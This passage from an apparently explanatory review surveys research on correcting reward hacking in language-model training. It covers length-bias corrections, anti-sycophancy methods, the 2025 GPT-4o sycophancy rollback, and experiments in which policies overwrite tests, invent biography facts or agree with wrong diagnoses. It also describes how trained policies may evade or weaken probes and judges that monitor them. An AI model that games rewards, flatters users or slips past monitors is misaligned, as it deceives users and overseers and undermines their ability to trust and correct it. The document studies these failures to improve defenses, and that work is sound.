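| Skywork Llama, 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the direction did better overall, improving the choices of four of the five reward models. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer worked on both this method and the re-test, so an independent comparison would be useful. Both corrections worsened the choices of the AllenAI model, the only one that had favoured shorter answers to begin with. On grade-school maths problems, subtracting the curve also cut that model's share of correct choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

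Most of these effects are small, and the win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length despite the adjustment. The researchers did not measure confidence or any other untargeted feature here, so they can't say whether the failures are substitution or overcorrection. The re-test does show that a correction can nearly eliminate a bias in the figure its designers report while strengthening it in the comparisons that determine which answer wins.

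### Reward models that prefer short wrong answers

Developers can also correct the bias earlier, when they choose the reward model's training data. The Skywork and AllenAI reward models were both trained on data selected to remove the preference for verbosity, but Fein and colleagues found that this approach can overcorrect.

They used grade-school maths problems, where an answer can be lengthened without becoming less correct. For each problem they had a language model write a correct solution, a wrong solution and a padded version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the padded ones 477. A reward model that rewards correctness should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

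None of the five reward models judged the solutions independently of length. The older DeBERTa model was no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that one was padded, so it was responding to length, not the maths. Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was padded. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since readers also prefer concise solutions, but it becomes a fault when it outweighs correctness. A policy trained on such a reward model could gain reward by being brief at the expense of being correct, and a monitor that looks for padding would not detect this.

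In the re-test, all three Skywork models also showed some of the old bias, giving somewhat higher scores to longer answers on everyday requests. Whether a reward model favors length too much or too little seems to depend on the task, so applying the same correction to every task may improve scoring on some and worsen it on others.

Bharadwaj and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training reward models on additional comparisons in which the padded, flattering or otherwise distorted answer was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the distorted answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held steady. So a correction can reduce several biases without an obvious loss elsewhere, though most of the disagreement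 with people remained. These figures describe choices between fixed pairs of answers, and a policy optimized against the improved reward model might still find answers unlike any in those pairs.

### Thirty published corrections

To see how common such failures are, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers that propose or test corrections for biased rewards, many of them for length. They sort the evidence into three groups:

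- For 5 papers, quality fell in at least one setting. In two of these cases, the evidence comes from the best-of-N re-test and not from the papers themselves.
- For 12 papers, quality rose after the correction, but the researchers did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- For 13 papers, the published results don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

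One of the failures is less clear-cut. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to a method that trains directly on preference pairs, and at one setting the policy's win rate on a summarization task dropped from about 56% to about 45%. They did not consider the drop statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

The group of 12 includes some substantial gains. In one paper, human judges preferred the corrected policy about 57% of the time, with ties counted as half, even though its answers were shorter. In another, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37%. In one of the few papers that tracked an untargeted behaviour, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, which could be a very mild case of a contaminated success.

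None of the 30 papers measured enough to show that a correction removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or removing something useful. Most of the corrections may well have worked, but none of the papers checked whether the trained policy had become more confident, which happened in the one length experiment that measured it.

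## Does anti-sycophancy training remove the pull towards pleasing the user?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. It is harder to measure than length because agreement alone doesn't prove it. Users are often right, and some work deserves praise. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's judgement changes with what the user seems to want to hear. If one user says they love a poem and another says they hate it, the model should rate the poem the same for both.

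### Why agreement earns reward

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and reward models learn this preference from their choices. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. They also cite a more recent study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the preferred responses in preference datasets were more validating and less direct.

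The same incentive can produce worse behavior than flattery. Wen and colleagues (2025), also cited there, found that models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence. Human approval rose, but correctness hardly changed.

Models can learn to please the user through imitation as well as through reward. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on warmer conversations, without any preference training, and the models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often. Patching the reward wouldn't necessarily remove a habit learned through imitation.

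### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in two posts, the second titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

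The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the sycophancy.

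OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the launch checks evaluated sycophancy. The comparison test was also poorly suited to finding the problem, because it measured what users liked, and users tend to like sycophantic answers.

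Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, treat behavioural problems as a possible reason to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could opt into.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the pull towards pleasing users was there before the update, and another part of the reward was holding it back. A low rate of flattery in March would have shown that the two were in balance, but not that the pull was gone. Withdrawing the update restored that balance but didn't change the human preferences that cause agreement to be rewarded.

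### Training on corrected examples

Developers can also teach a model directly that the user's opinion shouldn't affect its answer. The method goes back to Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, who built their examples as follows:

1. They took labelled examples from public language datasets and turned each into a claim that was clearly true or false, such as a claim that a certain film review is positive.
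2. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, choosing the opinion at random so that it carried no information about the truth.
3. They removed claims that the model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. Otherwise the model would have had to guess, and could not have learned to rely on its own knowledge over the user's view.
4. They fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer whatever the user thought, mixing in ordinary instruction data so that it kept its other skills.

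The trained models followed the user's opinion less often on questions about politics and philosophy, which have no agreed answer and were unlike the training claims. All but the smallest also became better at rejecting incorrect sums that the user had endorsed. This is some evidence for the optimists, because the effect of the training extended to new subjects. But in every test the user stated an opinion and the model had to agree or disagree with a claim.

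Much flattery doesn't involve agreeing with a stated opinion. Researchers use the term *social sycophancy* for behaviour that protects a user's self-image, such as reassuring someone who has behaved badly or accepting their framing of a dispute. A user who was at fault but asks how to make a friend apologize hasn't stated a claim that the model could reject. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that uncritical acceptance of a flawed premise was particularly resistant to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Cheng and colleagues used a different method from Wei and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. But a developer who tested only for agreement with stated opinions could see a large improvement and miss social sycophancy.

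### Reward models that side with the user

Corrective examples change the policy. If developers then continue reinforcement learning with a reward model that favours agreement, they will reward the policy for becoming sycophantic again, so it matters how sycophantic current reward models are.

Fein and colleagues tested this on the same five reward models they used to study length. They used only questions where the reward model gave its highest score to the right answer, so there was no good reason for a user's wrong suggestion to change that. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and scored the options again.

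| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, 8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. All five reward models were sycophantic, but the three Skywork models were clearly less so than DeBERTa. The AllenAI model is also recent, but it sided with a mistaken user almost as often as DeBERTa did. It did better than DeBERTa almost entirely in cases where the user was right.

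Some of these errors may not be sycophancy. DeBERTa had previously answered all of these questions correctly, yet it sided with the user only about 60% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. So it often chose a wrong answer after the user suggested the right one, which a pull towards agreement can't explain. The longer prompt may have confused it. Confusion explains a much smaller share of the larger Skywork Qwen model's errors, since that model abandoned the right answer in only 4% of cases when the user suggested that answer and in 24% when the user suggested a wrong one.

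The researchers then tried removing a direction from the reward model's activations, the correction that had worked fairly well for length. It failed for sycophancy because they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

The reward models had chosen the right answers before anyone made a suggestion, so a correction that removed only the effect of agreement should not have changed those choices. The researchers conclude that agreement is *entangled* with useful information, meaning that the activations representing one also partly represent the other.

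A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose a reward model represents correctness along one direction and agreement along another, and its score depends on how far an answer lies along the first. Let $k$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. Removing the agreement direction then multiplies the effect of correctness on the score by

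$$1-k^2$$

If $k$ is 0.2, correctness keeps 96% of its effect, so the correction does little harm. If $k$ is 0.8, correctness keeps only 36%, and the reward model gets much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The two may overlap because users who suggest an answer are often right, which makes agreement evidence of correctness in much of the training data. Length is also partly informative, but it depends only on the answer, while whether agreement is sycophantic depends on what the user said and what is true. A single direction may not capture that combination.

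The failure doesn't show that sycophancy can't be removed, because the researchers tried only a simple linear correction. They also studied only one kind of sycophancy, on questions with known answers, and did not train policies on the reward models. But the result suggests that a crude patch is more likely to overcorrect for sycophancy than for length. A policy that learned to distrust its users would score well on a test where users are always wrong.

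### Penalizing a change of judgement

Gaebler and colleagues had more success with a reward that keeps sycophancy separate from other features. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A judging model scores an answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To set the starting weights, they had each of three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) rank possible answers according to the constitution, and fitted the weights to these rankings.

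The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the resulting reward would have encouraged it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see the incentive towards sycophancy as a number and change it, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

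They also changed how the judging model scores sycophancy. The first version of the item looked for signs such as praise, which can be deserved. In the revised version, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the model, and scores how far the original answer's judgement has moved from it. Tone and length don't count. The new reward is

$$r' = r_0 - \lambda\,\sigma\,(g_{\mathrm{syc}} + g_{\mathrm{ind}})$$

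where $r_0$ is the original reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the possible answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score $g_{\mathrm{syc}}$ measures movement towards what the user wants to hear, and $g_{\mathrm{ind}}$ measures movement away from it, which the researchers call performative independence. Each runs from 0 to 4. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the user's opinion shifts an answer by two points in either direction, the answer loses two standard deviations of reward. Without the second score, a policy could avoid the penalty by contradicting its users, which would be a simple case of redirection.

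For each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, the researchers prepared five pieces of feedback, one for each rating from 1 to 5. They selected the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. They then tested the model on 200 new texts of the same kinds and 200 arguments, a kind of text not used in training. They measured the average difference between the rating it gave a text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it.

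Penalizing sycophancy substantially reduced this difference in all three models, on arguments as well as on poems and mathematics. At the stronger penalties, the difference was smaller than in every comparison model. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, which the researchers attribute partly to errors by the judge. Scores on MMLU and on a test of instruction-following did not fall consistently as the penalty increased.

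This looks more like removal than the other corrections do. The penalty applies to any change in judgement, however the model words it, so a policy can't avoid it through subtler flattery. It also covers the most obvious replacement. The improvement carried over to a kind of text the models had not seen in training.

But the experiment gave redirection little opportunity. The policy imitated answers from a fixed set, whereas in reinforcement learning it would have searched for new ways to earn reward. The researchers acknowledge that stronger optimization might lead to reward hacking, and that any behaviour missing from the rubric could become the new exploit. The arguments tested the same kind of flattery in a new kind of text, since users still said whether they liked the arguments. A useful follow-up would test whether the same models also became less willing to reassure someone who had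 behaved badly.

The difference in ratings would also shrink if a model started giving every text a 3. Comparing its ratings with those of independent readers would show whether its judgement had become more reliable or only less variable.

### Shorter answers and more agreeable ones

Sycophancy is also linked to reply length, so a patch for either could affect the other. Lamparth and colleagues studied this link using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster at fault, and analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models. A judging model labelled whether each reply endorsed the poster's actions.

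After the researchers accounted for differences between models and posts, endorsing replies were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), or roughly twenty words. They were shorter on average in only six of the eight models. One likely reason endorsing replies tend to be shorter is that a reply can endorse someone in a sentence, while criticism usually needs an explanation and some tact.

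A length penalty could therefore make a model more sycophantic, even if the reward for agreement stayed the same, because it would favor short replies, which endorse the user more often than long ones do. Training a model to challenge its users could also make its replies longer, and developers who then penalized the extra length would undo some of the improvement. If they looked only at length, they might mistake useful criticism for padding.

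These are predictions from a correlation, and the evidence for them is mixed. The length penalty in the previous section did not reliably change how often a policy abandoned correct answers, although giving in to pushback is a different kind of sycophancy from endorsing bad behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern as in the Reddit data, with warmer models giving shorter and more sycophantic replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877). But Beigi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy and found that the other increased too. In that setting, a patch for one might help with both. Correcting either verbosity or sycophancy may therefore raise or lower the other, so developers need to measure both afterwards.

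The Reddit data also show how much the choice of test matters. The researchers separately asked each model for a verdict on whether the poster was at fault. Unlike the open-ended replies, the verdicts had no reliable link with length. The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of replies. The models cleared the poster in 44.4% of verdicts and endorsed the poster in 38.7% of replies, which implies that about 11% of all replies endorsed a poster whom the same model had found at fault. A developer who tracked only the verdicts would have missed these cases, which make up nearly three in ten of the endorsing replies.

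## Does penalizing caught hacks stop the hacking?

Length penalties and sycophancy training target one feature of an answer. For hacks such as overwriting tests, developers can target the behaviour itself by running a monitor during training and removing the reward from every response it flags. In two of the most direct tests of this patch, the same researchers used the same small model and the same loophole but got nearly opposite results.

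### An encouraging first result

In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda published an early version of their coding experiment as a forum post, *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. Before training, it tried to overwrite them in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked 79% of the time on test problems. Another 14% of the time, it overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct.

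The researchers then repeated the training with several monitors, including a perfect one that used the true labels. Hacking stayed at about 0% when they penalized the responses this monitor flagged, but rose to 0.9% when they discarded those responses instead. Nobody has a perfect monitor outside an experiment like this, but a penalty based on a probe did just as well. With that penalty, hacking was 0%, and no run produced more than three hacks among roughly 51,000 responses.

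The probe did better than its accuracy would suggest. It classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training, yet with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, one of three runs began hacking, bringing the average hacking rate to 15%. The researchers speculated that the probe was detecting some precursor of hacking, but the result could also have been luck, because with three runs per condition a single bad run determines the average. Other combinations also failed, including one in which a judging model chose which responses to discard and two of the three runs ended in hacking.

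### The same patch with longer training

In the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues penalized responses flagged by a probe or a judging model, but the policy still learned to hack in most runs. The penalized policies also learned less programming than one trained without the loophole. Those trained with the judge ended up slightly better at programming than the original model, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse.

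Several things had changed between the two studies:

| | 2025 post | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Runs per condition | 3 | 10 |
| Examples used to train the main probe | Hacks of this loophole and two similar ones | Deception in general, unrelated to the coding task |
| Judging model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
| Main measure of hacking | Average rate on test problems | Share of runs in which hacks outnumber correct solutions, or the policy largely stops solving problems |

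The researchers did not vary these one at a time, so it is unclear which one reversed the result. Some of their other experiments narrow it down a little.

The perfect monitor gives the cleanest comparison because its labels are correct in both studies, so a worse monitor can't explain the different results. Discarding the hacks it flagged kept hacking below 1% in 2025, but in the longer experiment hacking broke out in four of the ten runs. The earlier runs already showed a slow rise in hacking, so the extra training probably mattered. The number of runs may have mattered too, since if 40% of runs fail, three runs will all look fine about one time in five.

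These failures happened because the definition of a hack was narrow. A response counted as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and its own solution was wrong. Responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training with full reward, which reinforced the overwriting. Responses that met the definition were only discarded, which didn't discourage them the way a penalty would have.

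The probe's training data probably mattered as well. In the 2026 study, the researchers also built a probe from actual hacks in three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, no hacking broke out. The penalty also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new random seeds, which is closer to the 2025 result. But the probe became less sensitive in the new runs. It scored the same text 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the trained policy's activations than on the original model's.

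### Why accuracy was a poor guide

The judge's and the probe's accuracy on labelled examples before training did not predict how either monitor would perform once the policy was training against it. On that test, the judge classified 86% of responses correctly and the probe 76%. Developers would naturally use such a test to choose a monitor.

To test how much accuracy alone matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, including real ones that had scored higher before training. They also preserved what the policy learned about programming at least as well.

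Simulated and real monitors differ in which hacks they miss. A simulated monitor that misses one hack in ten misses a different tenth each time, so no kind of hack is more likely to go undetected than another. A real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of hack, and reinforcement learning favours those kinds, as in the earlier calculation with two variants of an exploit. Training against a real monitor can therefore produce hacking that it misses. Simulated monitors aren't practical, since building one requires already knowing the right answers, but they show that the real monitors didn't fail simply because they made too many mistakes.

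The comparison of judging models supports the same conclusion. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost identical accuracy before training (85.2% and 85.7%), but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1 is the more capable model, and more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1, so extra reasoning isn't a dependable fix.

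Using a different judge to check the result wouldn't have solved the problem either. In three of the runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges that weren't used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The judges may share weaknesses, or the hacks may have become harder for any of them to recognize.

### How much should the monitor count?

A weak penalty fails because the policy can keep hacking and accept an occasional penalty, without having to evade the monitor. This happened when Wong and colleagues set the penalty at half the reward for a correct solution, or flagged only the most obvious cases. Across their experiments, fewer runs ended in hacking when the monitor accounted for a larger share of the reward early in training (a correlation of −0.65).

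Penalizing more heavily also caused problems. With probes, a larger share for the monitor correlated with a larger loss of sensitivity, although this correlation was weaker (−0.24). In the most aggressive setting, where the penalty rose with the probe's score up to twice the value of a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed and the policy stopped solving problems. The researchers rightly count this as a failure of the patch, because the useful work had almost disappeared along with the flags. Collapse was rare overall, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs.

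Discarding the responses that a probe flagged avoided the loss of sensitivity entirely. In some of those runs, the model still hacked, using responses that the probe could not detect from the start. Discarding did not have this advantage when the monitor was a judge.

The other way to change the balance is to raise the average reward for honest attempts. Wong and colleagues estimate that under a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The second figure assumes that the policy solves 35% of problems, its typical rate when hacking breaks out, and is consistent with a monitor that wrongly penalizes a tenth of honest attempts. On those assumptions, the two averages are equal when the policy solves 20% of problems, which is roughly where this model started. On a problem the policy never solves, a hack earns much more on average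 than an honest attempt.

Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, 60% of the easier runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard problems, and hacking began about 70 steps later. To check whether hacking was only delayed, they extended the easier runs to 800 steps, and the rates hardly changed. Easier problems also reduced hacking when a monitor was present.

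### Better designs in medicine and biography

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in two other tasks. They lowered the monitor's threshold so it flagged more responses, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, if the monitor was a probe, discarded flagged responses instead of penalizing them.

The medical chat task, in which a policy earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, gave the best results. The original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The improved version cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a policy trained without the partial credit. Medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. With the improved judge, sycophancy fell by 23.2 points with no measurable loss of accuracy.

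The improved probe achieved this even though it was a crude filter. Lowering its threshold raised the share of sycophantic answers it caught from 18% to 75%, but it then also flagged 48% of the acceptable answers. Discarding those acceptable answers did little damage here, perhaps because the policy could generate plenty more. It might do much more damage where a single attempt takes hours of computing.

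In the biography task, the policy writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for detail, correctness and quality. The loophole is that detail counts double. Unmonitored policies exploited it by inventing facts. This raised their detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered their correctness score (the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports) from 0.23 to 0.11.

Here the penalty's effect depended on the monitor. Penalties from the original judge had no effect, while those from the improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, which met the researchers' definition of full suppression. Penalties from the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. That probe had caught 68% of the hallucinations in its test data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared as hacking took hold.

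Even the successful judge only partly restored correctness, which averaged 0.32, well above the unmonitored figure but well below the 0.49 that policies reached without the loophole. A response counted as a hack only if its detail score was above 0.70 and its correctness below 0.20. Because the reward still put doubled weight on detail, the policy may have been giving up some accuracy for detail without meeting that definition. The monitor's false alarms could also have slowed its learning, and the number of hacks isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

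Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for designing the task carefully. They tested one small model on loopholes they built themselves, so larger models could do better or worse.

### A penalty that carried over to other hacks

*Countdown-Code* reports results more favorable to penalties. In its arithmetic puzzle, the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the program that checks it, and can cheat by editing either the problem or the checker.

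Most of the models tested did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers first trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating. After that, several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The worst affected, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on more than 96% of puzzles, and the researchers used it to test their remedies.

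An honest solution earned 1 point, and a hack earned 1 point minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, larger penalties reduced it more, and the policy kept improving at the puzzle itself. This is impressive because even the largest penalty left a hack worth 0.25 points, more than a failed honest attempt.

The researchers also tested the policies on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. As the penalty increased, hacks made up a smaller share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. On HumanEval the share dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, and on LeetCode it dropped from 0.14 to 0.03. In the puzzle, this model had learned to replace the checker, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected answers to the visible tests directly into its programs. Penalizing one form of cheating had therefore made another form rarer, as optimists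 about patching predict, instead of redirecting the model toward it.

The experiment compares policies trained with and without the penalty, so it doesn't show that a penalty can remove a habit the policy already has. The penalty may only have stopped reinforcement learning from strengthening the habit. The original model's hacking rate on HumanEval was 0.03, so much of the extra hacking remained even at the largest penalty.

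Every hack in the puzzle also required editing a file, so a program could detect it with certainty by comparing files. Such certainty is unusual, and it meant there were no detection errors for training to exploit. The result is good evidence for penalties with an exact check, but much weaker evidence for penalties that depend on a judge's opinion.

The same study also tested other remedies. Telling the policy not to modify the tests quickly suppressed hacking, but the stricter of two instructions also reduced its success at the puzzle to zero. Removing the cheating examples from the imitation data before reinforcement learning worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the policy solved about 78% of puzzles, the highest figure in the comparison. The researchers could remove these examples because they were able to check every one in advance.

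### When hacking falls and comes back

Hacking can also decline for a while without any patch. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with tests that the models could rewrite. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests but did it badly and earned no reward. They then went back to solving the problems without hacking. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests successfully, and hacking became dominant. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

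Wu and Tang suspected that the policies returned to hacking because honest work earned too little reward. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. A developer who introduced a patch around step 10 would have seen hacking attempts fall and might well have credited the patch.

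They went on to compare several remedies. One used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge and penalized whatever it considered a hack. The others relied on a *shortcut direction* in the model's activations, which Wu and Tang found by comparing pairs of sentences about taking or refusing an illegitimate shortcut, none of them about programming. Each response gets a score for how far its activations lie along this direction, and $z$ is that score relative to other responses to the same problem. In the most successful version, the reward $r$ becomes

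$$r' = r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\quad\text{when } z>0$$

and stays the same otherwise. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0.5 at $z=0$ towards 1. At a strength of 1, a hack worth 3.5 points with an above-average score keeps up to half its reward. At a strength of 2, it keeps nothing and usually ends up negative. This probably explains why hacking in Phi-4-mini dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% between those two settings.

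The table shows how often each policy hacked when it could rewrite the tests, and how many LeetCode problems it solved when it could not.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacked | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while the policy writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
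| Shortcut score subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward scaled down by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Every remedy reduced hacking, and the ordinary judge penalty came fairly close to the best. But with all of them, hacking remained far more common than in the last row, where the policy could not rewrite the tests during training and so never learned to. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method. They gave the policies access to study hacking, and a remedy like theirs would be more useful for loopholes that developers don't know about.

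Wu and Tang's best method needs a further check because it trains the policy against a measurement of its own activations, and Wong and colleagues' probes became less sensitive under that kind of training. Wu and Tang confirmed that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training, with or without hacking, but they don't report checking this in policies trained against it. They also write that the score comes from the end of the prompt. If that were literally true, every response to a problem would get the same score and the rewards would not change, so anyone repeating the experiment would first have to find out where the score was measured.

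A different approach limits how far training can change the model's processing of the prompt, and leaves the reward as it is. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, this kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where standard training led to rates of up to 100%.

### Hiding, or a change of view?

Wong and colleagues think their probes lost sensitivity because the penalty taught the policy to evade them. One of the researchers on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study of training against deception probes, offers another explanation in a comment on the 2025 post. The main coding probe was also a deception probe. If training rewards a policy for overwriting tests over hundreds of steps, the policy may stop representing this as deceptive, leaving the probe less to detect. The monitor would then fail even though the policy never learned to hide anything.

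To test the idea, the commenter quizzed the models on whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable. The original model endorsed overriding in 6 of 20 answers, a policy that had learned to hack without a probe penalty in 10, and one trained with the penalty in 14. The probe's scores on a fixed set of hacks also fell more after training with the penalty, by about 0.25 compared with 0.17 without it.

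The commenter also fine-tuned the original model to imitate hacks written by the policies trained against the probe. This fine-tuning used no monitor, but the probe's scores fell by 0.27 and the quiz result rose to 12. Those hacks might have carried traces of the penalty, so the commenter repeated the test with hacks the original model had written on request. The effect was about half as large, with a fall of 0.13 and a quiz result of 10.

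Practising hacks can apparently make a probe less sensitive even when nothing rewards the model for evading it. The quiz is weak evidence on its own, since a difference of 4 answers in 20 could easily be chance. The model may also have learned to evade the probe, because the change was larger with the penalty than without it.

Another reason Wong and colleagues suspected evasion was that the probe's scores fell most at the layer it was reading, and much less or not at all at other layers. The commenter replies that Wong and colleagues had chosen that layer because it carried the strongest signal of deception, so a real change of view should show up most clearly there.

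If practice at hacking weakens the monitor, developers can protect it with a penalty that stops hacking early. But if the penalty itself weakens the monitor, this can happen even while the penalty is working.

One of Wong and colleagues' runs looks like the second case. They used a probe with a very low threshold, which at first flagged about 60% of responses. The policy never hacked, so all the flags were false alarms. Over 400 training steps the flags almost disappeared, which would look like progress. But when they tested the probe on hacks from other runs, it caught 89% before training and 48% when applied to the trained policy's activations. The policy had not practised any hacks, so a change of view brought on by hacking can't explain the drop. More likely, training had removed whatever set off the false alarms, and the probe had been relying on some of the same signals to recognize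 real hacks.

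## Does repeated patching run out of exploits to patch?

In most of the experiments on caught hacks, the researchers had built the loophole themselves and knew what to look for. Developers usually don't know in advance which exploits exist, so they find one, patch it, train again and look for the next. This process could end if the reward has a limited number of flaws and each patch removes one, or it could continue indefinitely if the policy can always find something else that the reward overvalues.

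### Writing penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this cycle and ran it within a single training run. Their method, Dynalize, keeps an ordinary reward model as the main source of reward and adds a changing list of penalties:

1. Every five training steps, a language model called the proposer reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, with their reward-model scores and the current penalties.
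2. The proposer looks for flaws in the higher-scoring responses and describes them precisely enough for a judge to check on a single response. A flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and each round adds at most one penalty.
3. A second check discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers.
4. A smaller judging model checks every training response against the whole list.
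5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The reward at training step $t$ is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows flaw $j$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a reply with three listed flaws loses 1.5 points.

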